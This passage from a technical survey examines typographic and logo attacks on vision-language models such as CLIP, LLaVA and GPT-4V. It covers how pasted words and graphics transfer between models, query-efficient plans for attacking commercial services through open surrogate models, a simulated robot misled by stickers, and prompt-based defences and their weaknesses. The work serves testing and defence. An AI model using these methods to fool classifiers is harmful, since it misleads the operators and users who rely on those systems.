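Shortcuts learned in training do not always reinforce each other. *MiMu* (2025) reports on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current VLMs, trained on images in which the background, a watermark or both revealed the class. The test images had random backgrounds and watermarks, so a model that relied on either would make mistakes. The model trained with only the background shortcut performed worst, and the one trained with only the watermark shortcut performed best of the three. The model trained with both fell in between, apparently because it relied less on the background when the watermark was also available.

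In this experiment, the shortcuts partly replaced each other, which fits an earlier finding by Li and colleagues in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. But both results concern what a model learns when several shortcuts are available, while an attacker pastes marks onto an image after training. Two shortcuts that competed during training could still add up when both point to the same wrong class.

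### Searching for pairs

A tester should try artifacts in pairs, whether or not they reinforce each other, because a classifier that withstands each artifact alone may still fail when the effects of two add up. Testing every pair is impractical. A collection of 87,000 artifacts contains about 3.8 billion pairs, and testing each pair on ten images would take 38 billion queries. Pairing each of the 50 best texts with each of the 50 best graphics would take only 25,000 queries on the same number of images.

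If the model returns scores, the tester can shorten the search further by adding the score shifts that two marks cause separately and testing the pairs with the largest predicted effect. This method misses marks that work only together, so some pairs drawn at random from the whole collection are also worth testing. If one pair in a thousand interacted strongly, a random sample of 5,000 pairs would contain about five of them.

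## Whether artifacts found on one model work on another

An attacker often can't run a full search on the model they want to fool, because a two-class search takes 870,000 queries, which an online service may charge for, limit or detect. The attacker can instead run the search on their own copy of an open model and test only the most effective artifacts on the service. Testing 50 artifacts on 100 images each takes 5,000 queries. This plan depends on transfer, which means that an artifact found on one model also misleads another.

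### How to measure transfer

A tester runs the search on a source model and keeps the top-ranked artifacts. They paste these onto new images and record how often a second model chooses the target class. Repeating this for every pair of models fills a table with one row per source model and one column per tested model. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Model used for the search | Success rate on CLIP | Success rate on SigLIP |
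|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80% | 48% |
| SigLIP | 64% | 60% |

The artifacts found on CLIP succeed on 80% of images there and 48% on SigLIP, so they retain 60% of their original success rate. Readers could easily mistake a report of "60% transfer" for a 60% success rate on SigLIP.

Retention also depends on how easy the second model is to fool. In the example, even a search on SigLIP itself reaches only 60%, so the artifacts from CLIP achieve 80% of what a direct search would. In the other direction, the artifacts from SigLIP retain 107% of their success, because CLIP is more vulnerable to begin with, but they too achieve only 80% of what a direct search would. With $s$ for the source model and $t$ for the tested one, the two ratios are:

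$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{s \to t}}{\text{ASR}_{s \to s}}, \qquad \text{share of a direct attack} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{s \to t}}{\text{ASR}_{t \to t}}$$

Someone defending a particular model mainly needs the plain success rate on that model. The second ratio is better for judging whether two models share a weakness.

The masking check complicates the comparison because it excludes images that a model misclassifies when the artifact's area is blank. Each model therefore has its own set of eligible images, and a fair comparison uses only images eligible for both. The tester should also try random marks on the second model. If almost any mark changes that model's prediction, the artifacts will seem to transfer even though the search contributed nothing.

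### Web artifacts across models

Qraitem and colleagues filled in such a table for their web artifacts. Success rates stayed high when they moved text, graphics with text and graphics without text from one model to another. The rates fell most when the target was a SigLIP model, but they were still substantial. They conclude that changing the training objective will not be enough to remove the weakness.

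SigLIP was also less vulnerable than CLIP when the search was run directly on SigLIP. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if every artifact exploited the same association in both models.

The most quoted transfer result, "up to 90%", could be either the success rate on the second model or the share of the original success rate that is retained there. If it is a retained share, an artifact that succeeded on 90% of images on the first model would succeed on 81% on the second, and one that started at 50% would fall to 45%. Qraitem and colleagues write in their introduction that artifacts "retain up to 90% effectiveness" on another model, which describes a retained share. But their table reports success rates, and they also give 90% as the highest success rate for single artifacts without any transfer, so a success rate is the more likely meaning. On either reading, 90% describes the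 best case rather than a typical pair of models.

Qraitem and colleagues also say that transfer makes it possible to attack unseen models, but many of the models in their study are closely related. They include CLIP encoders of different sizes and LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder. Even models with separate training data can be related, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the image-caption pairs in its datasets. The results are good evidence that an attacker can search on one version of CLIP and attack another, but weaker evidence about a model whose developer used a different encoder and different data.

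#### Logos found on CLIP and used on LLaVA

The logo study SLANT tested whether logos that mislead CLIP also mislead LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. Qraitem and colleagues searched for logos that made CLIP associate faces with negative adjectives. They pasted these logos onto faces from two datasets and asked LLaVA to choose between two opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous".

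LLaVA chose the negative adjective more often as the number of logos increased from zero to four. The question stayed the same, so a general preference for one of the two options cannot explain the increase. The team concluded that the language model does not fully override the logos' effect on the encoder.

An attacker who knows which encoder an LVLM uses can therefore search on the encoder alone, which is faster than generating a text answer for every image. But the test is weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar model, because the attacked LVLM contained the same encoder that was used to search for the logos.

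### Misleading text across models

The earliest cross-model results for LVLMs come from the self-generated attacks of 2024. GPT-4V wrote a wrong class name and a sentence to support it, and Qraitem and colleagues showed the text to GPT-4V and three other models. Only the other three rows of this table measure transfer, because GPT-4V was attacking itself:

| Model | Accuracy without text | With a random class name | With GPT-4V's text | Share of accuracy lost to GPT-4V's text |
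|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 31.8% | 56% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 9.9% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 75% |
| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 22.4% | 19% |

GPT-4V and LLaVA both lost 40.9 percentage points of accuracy, but this was a much larger share of LLaVA's original accuracy. Qraitem and colleagues give GPT-4V's loss in percentage points (41%) but give LLaVA's and InstructBLIP's as a share of their original accuracy (80%), which makes GPT-4V look more robust than it was.

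Much of the apparent transfer would have happened with any class name. A random class name lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 23.5 points and InstructBLIP's by 33.4. GPT-4V's text lowered them by only a further 17.4 and 11.9 points, but it had a larger added effect on GPT-4V itself, at 34.2 points. On photographs of aircraft, a random class name lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy to 4.7%, slightly further than GPT-4V's text did (5.3%).

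The team also asked the underlying language model to write the misleading text without the image. This text lowered LLaVA's accuracy to 11.5% and InstructBLIP's to 13.9%, about as far as the text written with the image, but lowered GPT-4V's only to 58.1%. Tailoring the text to the picture made it much more effective on the strongest model, while almost any plausible text misled the weaker ones.

#### Why MiniGPT4-2 lost so little

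The likely reason, as Qraitem and colleagues suggest, is that MiniGPT4-2 recognises text poorly. If a model cannot read the word "Audi" in the margin of an image, the word's meaning cannot mislead it.

The model's accuracy also had less room to fall because it was already low on clean images. A tester can separate the two explanations by asking the model to copy out the pasted text. If accuracy falls only on images where the copy is correct, poor reading protects the model. This protection is a poor basis for a defence because it would disappear as soon as the developer improved the model's reading.

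#### Words chosen with CLIP

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on InstructBLIP. They wrote a wrong class name, chosen either at random or by its similarity to the image in CLIP, in a white margin above each photograph. InstructBLIP then had to choose between the correct class and the written one:

| Choice of word | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62% | 49% |
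| Similar to the image according to CLIP | 63% | 39% |

Adding a similar word to the image lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 24 points, while adding a random word lowered it by 13. The extra loss comes from the written word and not from similar classes being harder to reject, because InstructBLIP did equally well with both kinds of alternative before the word was added. With similar words, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so InstructBLIP chose the written word more often than the object in the photograph.

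Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 61% and 51%, but these include images that InstructBLIP got wrong before the attack. The losses of 24 and 13 points better measure the effect of the words.

They call this a "greybox" attack because InstructBLIP's image encoder is similar in structure to CLIP's and its training data overlaps substantially with CLIP's. The words were ordinary class names, so the result does not show whether "senors" or a logo would transfer too.

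### The same sticky notes on 111 models

The sticky-note photographs in SCAM show how widely models share a weakness to text. They cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, which Westerhoff and colleagues did not select to fool any particular model. The team tested 99 VLMs and 12 LVLMs on all three versions of each scene (handwritten, painted over and digital).

A test of transfer needs a baseline, such as the average drop of 26 percentage points that the handwriting caused in the VLMs' accuracy. If an unselected word already misleads a model on a quarter of images, an artifact found through a long search on another model offers little advantage if it succeeds on 30%.

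Digital notes predicted whether handwritten ones would work less reliably for LVLMs than for the other VLMs. On average, 325 handwritten notes fooled an LVLM, but only 201 of these (62%) also fooled it in digital form, compared with about 95% for the other VLMs. A tester who tries only digital marks on an LVLM could miss many physical attacks that would work.

#### Encoder size

Qraitem and colleagues found larger CLIP encoders more vulnerable to text, but SCAM's results for LAION-2B suggested that smaller patches could be the reason. The full results for SCAM allow a broader check, because they include the same three network designs trained on several collections. The table gives their accuracy on the handwritten notes, so lower figures mean greater vulnerability:

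| Training data | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% | 66.8% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| DataComp, largest version | 79.3% | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| MetaCLIP, full version | 79.9% | 60.8% | 63.1% |

For four of the five collections, the largest encoder was clearly more vulnerable than the smallest, as Qraitem and colleagues found. But most of the change usually came between the first two columns, where the networks are about the same size and only the patches become smaller. The larger network in the last column had a smaller and less consistent effect. OpenAI's version of ViT-L-14 for larger input images, which preserve more detail, was less accurate still, at 33.9%. How well an encoder can pick out small letters therefore seems to matter more than its size. LAION-400M is an exception that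 patch size does not explain.

This could make artifacts transfer better in one direction than the other. Fine lettering that works on an encoder with 14-pixel patches may be illegible to one with 32-pixel patches, while large, plain letters are more likely to work on both.

#### Language-model size

A larger language model often helped. The LLaVA versions were one example, and the Gemma 3 family shows a similar pattern:

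| LVLM | Accuracy with the note painted over | Accuracy with the handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Larger models did not consistently do better here either. The middle Gemma model did worse than the smallest, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters. The commercial models did best, but their developers do not publish their sizes, so it is unclear whether size is the reason.

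GPT-4o and MiniGPT4-2 both lost little accuracy, probably for opposite reasons. A strong model may recognise the word and still answer the question about the object, while a weak one may never recognise the word. The most vulnerable models are probably those in between, which can read a label but often mistake it for a description of the object. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that LLaVA models with larger language models also do better on reading tests, even with the same image encoder. The link between reading and robustness remains uncertain, however, because a study they cite by Kimura and colleagues found the opposite relationship.

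### Why artifacts transfer

Models may share a weakness because they learned from similar data, because they contain the same image encoder, or because they can all read text in images. These explanations lead to different predictions about which models an artifact will fool.

#### Shared training data

Two models trained on similar web pages could both associate the Apple logo with "iPod", even if their designs differ. This explanation fits the high transfer rates for graphics that contain no words to read. It could also explain why transfer to SigLIP is lower, since SigLIP was trained on different images and with a different objective.

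If this explanation is right, artifacts should become less effective over time. Qraitem and colleagues note in SLANT that a logo's associations can change with marketing campaigns and public opinion, so models trained on newer web data may learn different ones. An attacker who searches for artifacts on an open model from 2021 would then have less success against a service whose model was trained on recent data.

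#### Shared image encoders

An LVLM built on CLIP's encoder receives any distortion an artifact causes in that encoder. SLANT's results on LLaVA fit this explanation, but they would also fit the other two.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested the role of the encoder by replacing it. They trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder, called CLIPA, and kept the language model, the LLaVA training data and the training procedure the same. On its own, the CLIPA encoder had been much more robust than OpenAI's. The table gives the accuracy without and with the handwriting:

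| | With OpenAI's encoder | With the CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 99.2% → 33.9% | 99.6% → 74.8% |
| Complete LLaVA model | 97.2% → 54.7% | 89.7% → 45.5% |

Using the more robust encoder did not make LLaVA more robust. The handwriting lowered the original model's score by 42.5 points and the new one's by 44.2. This may be because zero-shot classification uses a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives separate features for each patch. Information about the word could be weak in the single vector but still available in the patch features.

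The experiment does not rule out the encoder as a cause. Westerhoff and colleagues used only two encoders and one small language model, and did not tune the training settings for the new encoder. LLaVA with the new encoder was also worse at several ordinary tasks, which suggests that the encoder and the language model did not work well together. They cite a study in which an encoder trained to resist adversarial noise made LLaVA more robust.

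*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that results on an encoder predict those on the complete model. It found that the image regions that mattered most differed between two encoders, and also between LLaVA's encoder on its own and the full LLaVA model when answering. Adversarial noise can therefore fail on a second model, because it may change patches that the model hardly uses. A readable word should be less fragile, since it doesn't depend on the exact value of every pixel. But its best position may differ between models, so a tester should repeat the search for that position on the second model.

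#### Shared reading ability

If models fail because they recognise a word and treat it as evidence, the same word should work on any model that can read it, whatever its encoder or training data. The experiment in *QuISE* that changed either the look or the meaning of pasted text supports this. It used Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, two LVLMs from different developers. The figures are averages over both:

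| Version of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the misleading text | 88.9% |
| With the misleading text | 57.1% |
| Text with a different look | 64.6% |
| Text with a different meaning or none | 86.6% |

Changing the look of the text recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, while changing or removing its meaning recovered more than nine-tenths. One of the changes to meaning replaced random characters with symbols. Artifacts such as "J^P^N", which work on CLIP through similar spelling, may therefore transfer less well to modern LVLMs than correctly spelt words such as "Retirement".

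SCAM also reports results for encoders that resemble MiniGPT4-2. A ViT-B-32 encoder trained on a medium-sized sample of unfiltered web data scored 88.1% with the notes painted over and 89.8% with the handwriting visible. It had probably not learned to read the notes.

Some graphics may transfer between models because the models read them as text. Li and colleagues found that LVLMs often reported text in logos that contained none, even after the team flipped, rotated or blurred them. If several models read a famous logo as the company's name, the logo should transfer as a written word does. An obscure logo, such as the migrant education logo that made CLIP mistake a parking meter for a traffic light in SLANT, has no widely known name for the models to share.

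#### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A high transfer rate between CLIP and LLaVA fits all three explanations, because the two models share an encoder, its training data and its ability to read. A useful experiment changes one of these and keeps the others the same:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Train two identical models, one without any images that contain a certain logo | The logo misleads only the model that saw it in training |
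| Shared image encoder | Replace the encoder but keep the language model and the other training data | Artifacts found on the old encoder stop working |
| Shared reading ability | Use the same models but vary how legible the words are | Artifacts work only when the second model can copy out the text |

For the second experiment, average accuracy doesn't show whether two models fail on the same images. If each model failed on 40% of images, both would fail on about 16% if their failures were independent, but on 40% if they failed on exactly the same images. Westerhoff and colleagues showed that the two LLaVA models lost similar amounts of accuracy, but finding out whether the same notes fooled both would require comparing the results for individual images.

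Different kinds of artifact probably transfer between models for different reasons. Given the results in *QuISE*, the most convincing explanation for whole words is that both models can read them. Obscure logos seem more likely to transfer because the models share training data, though nobody appears to have tested a logo on a model whose training data lacked it.

### From a classifier to a robot

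A weakness in an encoder matters more if it also affects systems that act on the encoder's output. *Not What You Asked For* tested for this with a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. The attacker placed a sticker with the object's name, such as "cup", on a surface that the robot would pass before reaching the real object.

The robot's original object detector was not vulnerable to text, so the researchers added CLIP to make the final decision about which detected object was the goal. CLIP compared each object with the name of the goal, and any object with a cosine similarity above 0.28 could count as the goal. Real goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A clearly visible sticker could score as high as the real object, so no threshold would have accepted the object and rejected the sticker.

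The researchers used the 59 of 1,199 tasks in which the robot could at least find the object, pick it up and carry it to its destination when no sticker was present. With the sticker in place, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). It picked up the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. The robot stored CLIP's output in a map of the home and did not check it again before picking something up, so one mistake could determine the rest of the task.

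In the other 19 cases the sticker had no effect, which the researchers attribute to poor viewing angles and objects blocking the view. The rate therefore reflects some of the difficulties of a physical attack, although the home was simulated.

The study shows that a known weakness of CLIP can affect a larger system that includes it, but the robot was vulnerable because the researchers had added CLIP. They argue that other robots have a similar design, and they also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system that uses CLIP. Every sticker carried the exact name of the object, so the results do not extend to misspellings or logos.

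### Commercial models of 2026

No published study seems to have tested graphics found by a search on an open model against a commercial model of 2026. The closest is Lee and colleagues' study of AI-image detection, in which the Getty Images logo misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose the logo by hand, so their results show that a graphic can mislead such models, but not that a graphic's success on CLIP predicts its success on them.

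The other recent evidence concerns text. SCAM's commercial models date from 2024 and 2025 and were tested only on handwritten words. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested video models by adding misleading captions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, to every frame of a video. A range of recent models consistently followed the caption when it contradicted the video. This is a form of transfer, since one model wrote text that misled others, but the captions described a false event outright and contained no logos.

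A tester could fill the gap with about 3% of the queries a full search takes. They could search on two open models with different encoders and training data, keep the 50 artifacts of each kind that work best on both, and try each one on 100 images with the commercial service. The three kinds would take 15,000 queries, and testing the same number of random marks for comparison would bring the total to 30,000. Artifacts that fool two unrelated models are more likely to exploit something that a third has also learned. If none of them works, the service could still be vulnerable to marks that work only because of its own training data, and finding those would require a search on the service itself.

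## Describing the artifact in the prompt as a defence

Someone who runs a vulnerable classifier may be unable to retrain it but can usually change its prompts. Artifact-aware prompting describes the artifact in the prompt, or asks the model to describe it, before the model classifies the image. Researchers first tried this against pasted class names and later extended it to logos. It usually makes attacks less successful, but the gains are often small, and it causes new errors on some models.

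### How mentioning the mark can help CLIP

With CLIP, the operator adds the same phrase to every class description. If someone has pasted the word "KID" onto an older person's face, "a photo of a senior" becomes "a photo of a senior with the word 'KID' written on it", and the description of "child" gets the same ending. The word now matches both options, so it should no longer favour "child". Here is the invented example of the face again, with the new prompts added:

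| Prompts | Score for "senior" | Score for "child" | Probability of "senior" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.5 | 26.5 | 12% |
| Both mention the word | 28.5 | 28.0 | 62% |

Both scores rise because both descriptions now cover more of what is in the picture. The answer changes because "senior" gains 4 points and "child" only 1.5. If both had gained the same amount, "child" would have kept its lead and the defence would have failed.

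A simplified calculation suggests why the gains might differ. Write $v$ for the image vector, $t_c$ for the text vector of the plain description of class $c$, and $m$ for the text vector of the phrase about the mark, all of length 1. If CLIP's text encoder simply added the phrase to the description, the new cosine would be

$$\cos(v,\, t_c + m) = \frac{v \cdot t_c + v \cdot m}{\sqrt{2 + 2\, t_c \cdot m}}.$$

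The phrase adds the same amount, $v \cdot m$, to the numerator for every class, but the denominator is larger for a class whose description resembles the phrase. "Child" is close in meaning to "KID", so that class gains less. The scores in the table result if $v \cdot m$ is 0.285 and the phrase has a cosine of 0.73 with "senior" and 0.93 with "child".

The real text encoder does more than add vectors, so this is only a sketch. But it suggests that the defence works best when the description of the mark is closer to the target class than to the correct one.

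The defence also makes CLIP slower, because the stored class vectors can't be reused. Each new mark requires encoding every class prompt again, which means 211 text encodings per image for a task like Country211.

#### The attention explanation

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues wrote "dog" on a picture of a cat and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a score. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat's face for descriptions containing "cat" and the written word for those containing "dog". Replacing "an image of" with "the word" also moved the highlighting towards the lettering. The team concluded that pasted text misleads a model by attracting its attention, and that a more informative prompt can draw the attention back.

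The heat maps are good evidence that CLIP's image encoder registers both the cat and the word. But a prompt can't redirect the encoder's attention, because the encoder doesn't receive the prompt and produces the same image vector whatever the class descriptions are. A new description only changes what the program compares that vector with, and Grad-CAM then traces a different score back to the image.

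In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) built an image encoder to which the attention explanation would literally apply. The encoder takes the user's instruction as input and was trained on about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer. When given a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", it attended to the apple if asked about the fruit and to the label if asked about the text. This example is an illustration, not a measured success rate, and an operator can't get the same effect from CLIP by rewording its prompts.

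In LLaVA, the explanation is more plausible, because a different question can change which image features the language model uses.

### Early tests on CLIP and LLaVA

#### CLIP with the attack word in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues tested richer class descriptions on 500 ImageNet images, each with the name of a random wrong class printed on it. With plain prompts, CLIP chose between "an image of" the correct class and "an image of" the written one. The richer set kept both options and added a version of each that mentioned the written word. Accuracy rose by 30% for the smaller of two CLIP models and by 58% for the larger. These are probably percentage points, since the team also reports differences between accuracies in per cent elsewhere. If so, the larger model was right at most 42% of the time with plain prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing.

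The gains are impressive, but the defender had an unrealistic advantage because the team put the exact attack word into the prompt. The test therefore skipped the step of finding and reading the mark. The results show how much the defence can help when that step works perfectly.

The test also lacks a control in which the prompts mention a word that isn't in the picture. Longer prompts might by themselves change CLIP's answers, so without this control we can't tell how much of the gain comes from naming the right word.

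#### LLaVA with a request for a description

For LLaVA 1.5, the team did not reveal the attack word. They asked for a visual description of the image, which makes this a looser form of the defence, since the prompts never mention a mark. The test used 1,570 images and covered objects, colours, counting and common-sense questions:

| Instruction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
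|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.3% | 45.2% |
| Focus on visual aspects, then answer directly | 88.6% | 57.0% |
| Describe the image to answer the question | 93.4% | 69.3% |
| Describe it in detail | 93.5% | 72.2% |
| Focus on visual aspects and describe in detail | 92.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, then look for details missed the first time | 92.3% | 74.0% |

The longest prompt raised accuracy on attacked images by almost 29 points. The accuracy gap between clean and attacked images shrank by less, from about 42 points to 18, because accuracy on clean images also rose.

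Having the model write a description seems to matter more than telling it to focus. On LLaVA 1.6 and InstructBLIP, telling the model to focus on visual aspects but answer directly narrowed the gap by less than a point. Asking for a description narrowed it from 32.8 to 18.6 points for LLaVA 1.6 and from 27.1 to 15.0 for InstructBLIP. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the language model can draw on both the image and its own description when it answers.

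The defence helped less with counting than with colour. With the longest prompt, LLaVA 1.5 still lost 20 points on counting questions but only 9 on colour questions. A description is likely to mention colours but may not give the number of objects.

### Telling the model to ignore the text

A simpler defence is to tell the model to ignore any text in the image. In their 2024 study of self-generated attacks, Qraitem and colleagues found that this instruction helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA slightly, but made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-2 less accurate. No model recovered the accuracy it had without an attack. They concluded that InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-2 could not carry out the instruction. The defence also had little room to help MiniGPT4-2, because the attacks had barely affected it.

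Cheng and colleagues tried something similar on LLaVA 1.5 by adding the words "unaffected by typographic texts" to three of their prompts:

| Prompt | Attacked images, original prompt | Attacked images, words added |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on visual aspects, then answer directly | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Describe the image | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Describe in detail, then look for missed details | 74.0% | 78.1% |

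The extra words helped only when the model also described the image. When the model answered directly, the gap still narrowed from 31.6 to 30.1 points, which the team counts as an improvement. But it narrowed because accuracy on clean images fell from 88.6% to 87.1%, while accuracy on attacked images hardly changed. A tester should therefore always check accuracy on attacked images as well as the gap.

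The effect of such instructions on newer models also varies. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added unrelated pictures or text to science questions and told models to ignore irrelevant information. With added pictures, the instruction raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen2-VL model from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the pictures had not lowered this model's accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the task clearer. On a larger Qwen2-VL model, which the pictures had not affected either, the instruction lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.4%.

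A tester should therefore also try the instruction on clean images. If accuracy rises as much there as on attacked images, the instruction improves the model's answers in general and does little against the attack.

### Extending the defence to graphics

An operator can copy a pasted word into the prompt, but a logo has to be put into words first. For their web artifacts, Qraitem and colleagues did this in four steps:

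1. Text-recognition software reads any words in the image.
2. A separate detector finds logos and other symbols.
3. A captioning model describes each graphic.
4. The program adds the words and captions to the prompt.

An example in the team's conference slides also gives the position of the mark, describing an adult "with the word 'Senton' on the top left". The example in the paper's introduction mistakenly swaps the two words, suggesting a prompt about a senior with the word "youth" for a picture of a youth with "senior" pasted on it.

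The team prompted LLaVA itself to describe any text or graphics pasted onto the image as part of its answer, without using a separate detector or captioning model.

#### What the defence achieved

The defence lowered the success rate for all three kinds of artifact, by up to 15% "relative to standard prompts", which could mean a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. An attack that succeeded on 80% of images would drop to 68% on the first reading and 65% on the second. One that started at 40% would drop to 34% or 25%. At any of these rates, the attack would still work often enough to be useful. Qraitem and colleagues call the reduction moderate and say that prompting alone does not remove the threat.

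Text remained the most effective kind of artifact even with the defence in place. Graphics with text became significantly less effective, while the effectiveness of graphics without text changed least. The team concludes that graphics without text are the hardest to defend against. Part of the difference may arise because these graphics had the lowest success rates to begin with, and so had less room to fall. A drop from 30% to 25% is smaller in percentage points than a drop from 80% to 68%, but larger in relative terms.

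The simplified calculation for CLIP suggests another explanation. Mentioning "KID" lowers the relative score of "child" because the two words have similar text vectors. A Wi-Fi icon can push the image vector towards "Airbus", but the phrase "a Wi-Fi icon" may be no closer to "Airbus" than to "Boeing". Adding the phrase to both descriptions would then raise both scores equally, and "Airbus" would keep its lead. Comparing each caption's text vector with those of the classes would be an easy way to test this.

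### Results on newer models

The best recent test comes from *QuISE*, which used artifact-aware prompting as a baseline for a defence that edits the image. Four newer LVLMs first inspected each image for suspicious text or logos, then answered the question with the results of that inspection. The test covered 8,558 attacked images:

| Model | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Attack errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
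|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.8% | 46.2% | 19.9% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.2% | 45.2% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The fourth column gives the share of attack-induced errors that the defence corrected. The last column gives the share of answers that were right despite the attack but became wrong with the defence. For GPT-4.1-mini, these new errors affected about 5% of all images, slightly more than the defence gained on other images. A strong model gets many answers right despite the attack, so even a low rate of new errors among them can cancel the benefit.

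The results also depend heavily on the kind of attack. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Handwritten sticky notes | Text that blends into the scene | Self-generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +6.9 | +11.4 | +1.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −6.0 | +7.4 | +3.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | +10.8 | +21.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.5 | +6.6 | −4.0 |

For three of the four models, the defence helped least against the self-generated attacks, even though these did by far the most damage. These attacks also made up over half of the test images, which lowers the overall figures. On the sticky-note questions, the defence reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from an already high 92.9% to 86.9%.

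These gains are much smaller than the 29 points that Cheng and colleagues measured on LLaVA 1.5, but the two tests used different models, attacks and prompts. The difference in prompts may be especially important. The earlier prompts asked for a description of the whole picture, which gives the language model more evidence for the correct answer. The later ones asked about suspicious marks, and a list of those may only repeat the misleading text. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of prompt on the same model and images.

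All the attacks in *QuISE* used text, so the results don't show whether the defence protects newer models against logos.

### How the defence can fail

#### The system misses the mark

A mark has to be detected before the prompt can describe it. Text-recognition software may miss small or faint text, and a logo detector may not recognise an obscure logo. Any other defence that has to locate the mark first, such as painting over it, has the same problem.

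Suppose an attack succeeds at a rate of $s_0$ when the prompt leaves the mark out and $s_1$ when the prompt describes it correctly. If the system finds and describes a share $q$ of the marks, the overall success rate is

$$q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0.$$

If $s_0$ is 80%, $s_1$ is 40% and the detector finds three-quarters of the marks, the attack succeeds on 50% of images. An attacker who uses only marks that the detector misses still succeeds on 80%.

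The published results do not separate detection errors from the limits of prompting. Cheng and colleagues supplied the attack word in their CLIP test, so they avoided detection errors, while Qraitem and colleagues report only the combined result. A tester could separate the two by running the defence twice, once with the system's own descriptions and once with correct descriptions written by a person. If the second run does much better, the detector needs improvement.

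If the LVLM itself describes the marks, its description can also include text that isn't there. Li and colleagues found this with logos that contain no words.

#### The caption repeats the misleading association

A caption can bring the misleading association into the prompt. If a pension fund's logo makes a model answer "senior", a caption such as "the logo of a retirement fund" can push the language model further towards that answer. Qraitem and colleagues therefore aim for neutral captions, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". The word "hazard" is not completely neutral, however, so describing only the shapes and colours would be safer.

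The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that moving a misleading association from the picture into the prompt could make it stronger for LVLMs. Irrelevant text in the question generally lowered accuracy more than irrelevant pictures did. For CogVLM2, an added picture lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and an added hint by 8.1. For VL-Rethinker, a reasoning model, misleading or contradictory hints lowered it by about 3 points and irrelevant ones by about 1.

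For CLIP, a neutral caption might work less well than a suggestive one. In the simplified calculation, the phrase about the mark helps because it resembles the target class, and a description of shapes and colours would not have that resemblance. Cheng and colleagues got good results against pasted words with a defence that repeats the misleading word exactly. No published test seems to have compared neutral and suggestive captions for the same logos, so an operator should try both.

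#### The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images

The defence can also make text that belongs in the picture less useful for classification. If an aircraft has "Airbus" painted on its side, adding "with the word 'Airbus' written on it" to every class description could cancel out a useful clue because, by the same reasoning as before, the "Airbus" class would gain less than the other classes.

Researchers have tested this risk for LVLMs, with mixed results. LLaVA 1.5 became more accurate on clean images when it described them first. When Cheng and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a description instead of a direct answer, its accuracy on questions about colour fell from 86.2% to 76.9% on clean images and from 62.1% to 60.3% on attacked images. The gap between the two narrowed by more than 7 points, but only because accuracy fell more on clean images, so the narrower gap doesn't show that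 the defence worked.

The risk is greatest when the user's question is about text. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue that tests with questions only about objects reward models for ignoring text. In one of their examples, a driving system must ignore misleading text in a street scene when deciding whether the car can proceed, but must still read the speed limit. Their benchmark has four versions of each scene, which vary in whether the question is about an object or text and whether misleading words are present. They place the misleading words away from existing text, so a person could still answer correctly.

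They tested defences including the describe-first prompts of Cheng and colleagues, and found that neither strong LVLMs nor existing defences could both resist misleading text and read useful text reliably. An operator whose classes include brands, road signs or documents should therefore add images with genuine text to the test set before adopting the defence.

#### The attacker searches with the defence in place

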